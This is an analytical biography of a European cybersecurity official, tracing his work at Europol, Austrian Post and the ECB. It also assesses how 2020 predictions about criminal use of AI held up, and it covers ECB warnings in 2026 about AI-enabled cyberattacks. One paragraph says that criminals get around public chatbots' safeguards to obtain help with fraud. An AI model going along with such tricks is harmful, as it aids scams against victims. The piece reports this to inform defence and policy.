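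He added that "we" had covered these trends in reports on Europol's website. He may have meant Europol's study of ChatGPT from late March 2023, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of it. Both TechMarketView's *Europol highlights the impact of generative AI on law enforcement* (2023) and eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* credit the study to Europol's Innovation Lab rather than to individuals. Cybercrime specialists took part in the workshops it was based on, so he or his former team may have contributed, but by "we" he most likely meant Europol as a whole.

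For that study, experts from across Europol explored how criminals might misuse ChatGPT and tested how it responded to potentially criminal requests. They concluded that language models could make many criminal activities easier. Like much of the 2020 report, their findings were evidence of possible rather than actual misuse.

### The predictions and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The 2020 predictions about fraud have held up best. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had imagined a scammer whose software handles the first three emails with each target, so that people only spend time on those likely to pay. Europol's 2026 IOCTA, published on 28 April (Riehle, 2026, *IOCTA 2026*), describes voice chatbots that screen huge numbers of victims before a human takes over. The chatbots use the telephone instead of email, but they save criminals time in the same way.

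The report also correctly warned that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released only five months earlier, could help criminals write phishing emails in less widely spoken languages, imitate an executive's style and produce working code without much skill. In 2025, Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* covered several of the same dangers. It described gangs using AI to write messages in multiple languages and impersonate people, according to *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*, a notice from MCAC, an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland. The 2026 IOCTA adds that criminals use AI for help with coding and for call-centre fraud scripts.

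They were right that criminals would use AI as a service, but partly wrong about how. They expected AI to spread through the existing market for crime-as-a-service, because building it takes expertise and data that a seller could pay for by serving many customers. Dark-web sellers do offer language models without the usual safeguards. But criminals also often use public models and get around the safeguards, so legitimate companies have paid for much of the development. This blurs the line between use and abuse, since a criminal who tricks a public chatbot into helping with a fraud is doing both.

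Voice cloning and live video deepfakes are now easily accessible and require no specific technical skills, according to Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a summary of the 2025 assessment. The 2020 report had also warned that criminals could use deepfakes to make sexual images of children, and this has happened. In one case in the 2026 IOCTA, a man ran a subscription service for AI-generated abuse images, with a community of about 1,500 members. Police first arrested him in Denmark in 2024, and by the end of 2025 a wider operation had identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests.

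The evidence on malware is more mixed. Europol reports that ransomware groups use AI to assemble code and add AI features to the services they sell. It does not describe self-spreading ransomware that uses a neural network to pick targets, which the 2020 authors feared. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports that the agency believes AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a weakness. The 2020 tests looked for AI inside malware, while much of the later evidence concerns people using AI to write malware and choose targets.

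The more exotic scenarios have proved the least accurate. The authors described criminals trapping self-driving cars with false road markings, hijacking delivery drones and manipulating share prices through trading algorithms. They drew partly on an artwork from February 2020, in which Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 phones through German streets and made Google Maps show a traffic jam. The 2026 IOCTA has no cases of this kind. It concentrates on online crime, so it could easily miss some, but the authors' explanation for the shortage of deepfakes may also apply here, which is that most criminals want money and have easier ways to get it.

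Nobody has a good measure of how much crime now involves AI. The 2026 IOCTA relies mainly on qualitative information from investigations that Europol supported, which can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. The report is also inconsistent about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It calls them "a developing driver for crime" in its chapter on fraud, but says in its outlook that criminals already use them to run entire operations.

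INTERPOL (2026) links AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa. Such a link could mean anything from a chatbot correcting the grammar of a scam email to an agent breaking into a bank, and the two call for very different responses. Victims rarely know which tools the criminals used, so police would often need the suspects' devices or accounts to find out.

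## Security chief at Austrian Post and the European Central Bank

After EC3, Amann moved from studying attacks to defending organisations against them, first at Austrian Post and then at the European Central Bank (ECB). His biographies give no start date for either job, but they narrow the dates down.

### Dating the two moves

When Sonebäck asked about his current role, Amann said he had most recently been EC3's head of strategy. They also discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and Nordea's podcast about the report appeared in May 2023, so the interview took place between those dates. Amann had probably either not started at Austrian Post by then or not yet announced it.

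The earliest record of Amann at Austrian Post is a speaker biography from IDSF, online by 3 May 2024. Cyberviser's *Speakers*, a page for another security event, listed him as the group's chief information security officer (CISO) by 18 May. SoSafe's *Cybercrime Trends 2025* (2025), an industry report with a survey from December 2024, gave him the same title. Its German edition was online by 2 April 2025. The European Commission listed him at the European Central Bank (ECB) by 10 February 2026.

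He therefore spent roughly one to three years at Austrian Post. He most likely changed jobs between early 2025 and February 2026, although SoSafe may have collected his quotation some months before publishing the report. IDSF still listed his Austrian Post title in late 2026, almost certainly because nobody had updated the page.

### What a group CISO does

A CISO is responsible for an organisation's information security, and a group CISO also covers its subsidiaries. The job usually involves finding out which systems the organisation has, deciding which risks to deal with first, setting minimum rules, leading the response to an attack, and telling the board what is still exposed. According to Cyberviser, Amann's role covered Austrian Post and its subsidiaries in Austria and abroad, and included data protection.

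Swiss Post's *We fend off around 100 cyberattacks every month* helps explain why a postal company needs a security chief. Its security head, Marcel Zumbühl, said that modern logistics cannot work without robust IT, and reported around 100 targeted attacks and more than ten million phishing attempts a month. Such figures depend heavily on what a company counts as an attack, and Austrian Post's could be very different.

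A CISO's work differs from threat assessment mainly in that the CISO has to act on a threat, whereas EC3's assessments could only propose priorities to police forces. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in a program that controls parcel-sorting machines. An EC3 analyst would want to know which gangs were exploiting it and which countries had opened cases. A CISO has to find out, perhaps the same day, whether any of the group's sorting centres use the program, whether installing the fix would stop the machines, and who can approve that. If he waits until after the Christmas rush and attackers get in first, the company suffers the consequences of his decision.

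Some of his experience from EC3 would have carried over, because a group CISO also depends on people he does not directly manage. Österreichische Post's *Specialist in Strategic IT Security*, an undated job advert, describes work on security governance for the company and its subsidiaries. The specialist compares existing security with what it should be, arranges penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), sets up reporting, and makes sure somebody is accountable for each measure.

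### NIS2 and the two programmes

The European Commission credits Amann with leading two major security programmes at Austrian Post to comply with NIS2, an EU directive from December 2022. The directive generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations, usually those with at least 50 staff, in 18 sectors that society depends on, from energy and health to postal and courier services. In *NIS2 ohne Overkill*, slides for the Vienna chamber of commerce, Mandl describes binding duties for "essential" and "important" entities and a much wider scope than before. Both categories have largely the same security duties, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely. A large postal company would normally count as "important".

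These organisations must analyse their risks, prepare for incidents, keep backups, train staff, control access to their systems and assess their suppliers' security. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures, and states can hold them liable if they fail to. For important entities, the maximum fine must be at least 7 million euros or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

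A directive takes effect through national laws, and Austria missed the October 2024 deadline for passing one. A first bill had failed in parliament that summer, and the law that passed in December 2025 took effect only in October 2026. Amann was therefore probably preparing Austrian Post for duties that Austrian law did not yet impose, though subsidiaries in other EU countries may have faced them sooner. The delay gave the company more time, but it may also have made spending on these preparations harder to justify.

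A compliance programme usually begins with a gap analysis, which compares each legal requirement with what the company already does. For the 24-hour warning, the company has to work out who would notice an attack on a Sunday, who decides whether it is significant, and how a subsidiary reaches that person. If there is no answer, the company assigns the problem to someone, with a budget and a deadline, and then keeps evidence that the solution works, because an inspector will ask for it. Programmes can go wrong at this stage because a company may have a well-documented procedure that nobody has tried.

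Suppliers add to the work. Mandl notes that the security requirements now also affect companies the law doesn't regulate directly, and Swiss Post Cybersecurity's *NIS2* makes a similar point about Swiss firms that supply EU customers. Both sources come from businesses that sell help with compliance, but the point is sound because a company that has to answer for its suppliers' security will write demands into their contracts.

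His biography describes his responsibilities but does not explain how the two programmes divided the work or what they changed, so it does not show how well Austrian Post can withstand an attack.

### DORA and the post office's bank

Like NIS2, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is dated 14 December 2022, but it is a regulation, so it applies directly without national laws. Since January 2025 it has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other kinds of financial firm. It also puts technology suppliers that the sector depends on, such as large cloud providers, under EU oversight.

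Financial firms must manage their technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Some must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers use real attackers' methods on live systems. These tests show whether the firm notices an intrusion and can recover from it, which a review of its documents cannot show. Where DORA and NIS2 overlap, financial firms follow DORA.

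Amann led the NIS2 programmes and, according to the European Commission, "supported preparations" for DORA. Austrian Post probably had to prepare for DORA because of its banking subsidiary, bank99. Transport Journal's *Austrian Post welcomes CFO* (2025) reports that the group's new finance chief would also sit on bank99's supervisory board and focus on finance and IT. Amann may have had only a supporting role because the bank would have had its own people responsible for DORA.

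### His advice to companies

Amann gave his most detailed advice to companies in the Nordea interview, before he is known to have held the Austrian Post job. He recommended multi-factor authentication first, but told Sonebäck that no single measure gives complete protection and that companies need a comprehensive, proactive strategy. He called ransomware a top threat whose harm goes well beyond money, as attacks on healthcare had shown. He also warned that an attack can start from a connected fridge or light bulb, and that malware may spread much further than its makers intended.

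Multi-factor authentication is a good first choice because stolen passwords are common and it makes them much less useful. NIS2 names it among the measures that organisations should use where appropriate. Multi-factor authentication does little against attackers who exploit software flaws without logging in, so it cannot replace regular updates.

He also recommends building ties with the police in advance, which makes sense because a company has little time to find the right police unit during a ransomware attack.

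He repeated the case for cooperation in the SoSafe report, now as a company's security chief. He called collaboration between the public and private sectors essential and cited a saying that "it takes an international network to defeat an international network." This closely matches the thinking behind his partnership work at EC3. SoSafe sells security training and has an interest in readers feeling threatened, but Amann's remark doesn't rely on the company's survey.

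### Protecting the ECB's own systems

As head of the ECB's Digital Security (Cybersecurity) Division, Amann leads the strategy and operations that protect the bank's own digital assets, according to the European Commission. His work is separate from setting interest rates for the euro area and from banking supervision. The ECB has directly supervised the area's largest banks since 2014, and its supervisors check whether commercial banks protect their digital assets.

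The ECB is an attractive target because it knows its interest-rate decisions before they are announced and holds confidential information about the banks it supervises. Neither NIS2 nor DORA binds it directly, because a separate EU regulation from 2023 covers cybersecurity at EU institutions. Amann's experience with the two laws is still relevant, since the work of finding weaknesses, assigning responsibility and practising for incidents is much the same.

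The two sides of the ECB overlap in places. Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, says that supervisors have run exercises since 2023 to test their own readiness for a large cyber incident, possibly one that also affects the ECB's systems. The exercises started before Amann arrived, and Elderson does not mention his division, but an incident affecting the ECB's systems would plausibly involve it.

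There appear to be no public statements by Amann on AI from 2025 or 2026, so his remarks to Sonebäck from 2022 or 2023 are the latest available. He may have spoken at events with no transcript. A central bank's security staff also have good reason not to discuss its defences in public.

### The ECB's warnings in 2026

Other ECB officials have said a lot about AI. Their warnings are mainly for commercial banks, but Amann's division presumably faces the same threat.

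Much of the concern began with Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 13 May, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said euro-area banks had no access to it but should prepare anyway, according to Invezz's *ECB's Elderson urges euro zone banks to prepare for AI-led cyberattacks* (2026). On 26 May he hosted an online meeting on the subject with more than 300 participants from industry and the public sector, according to The Star's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026).

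In a speech on 3 June, Elderson said that tools like Mythos can now find and exploit flaws much faster than before, combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and turn software updates into weapons. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that an update repairs, then attack organisations that haven't installed it yet. If AI cuts this work from weeks to hours, a company that updates its systems once a month is exposed for most of that month.

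Elderson also gave reasons for some confidence. No cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank. The ECB had put 109 banks through a cyber stress test in 2024, and they had since dealt with almost three-quarters of the problems it found.

The supervisors followed up on 7 July with a letter to the chief executives of the banks they supervise directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster repair of software flaws, better monitoring, stronger protection for systems that face the internet, and checks on suppliers. In the longer term, banks should replace outdated technology and practise recovering from attacks. She presented AI as speeding up existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones, and based the request on DORA's existing requirements. To free up staff, the ECB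 postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

However, a bank that rushes every fix into use has less time to catch faulty ones, like the update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in July 2024. Buch acknowledged this tension by asking for rapid repairs that keep systems stable, but left each bank to find the balance. The plans may also have made Amann's job a little harder, because the ECB now has to protect them, and together they amount to a guide to the weak points of Europe's largest banks.

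It is hard to judge how urgent the threat to banks was by then. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) mentions a report in which the EU's financial supervisory authorities found that relatively few of the major technology incidents firms had reported under DORA were cybersecurity incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because Elderson noted that DORA had changed the reporting thresholds, so the ECB now received fewer reports of cyber incidents. The figures also describe past attacks, while the letter was about what attackers might do with newer tools.

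The ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, issued its own warning on the same day as the letter. It expected AI to favour attackers in the short to medium term and was concerned that the leading AI providers are outside the EU. In November the ECB published an article by Wendelborn (2026), *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. That month ECB president Christine Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).
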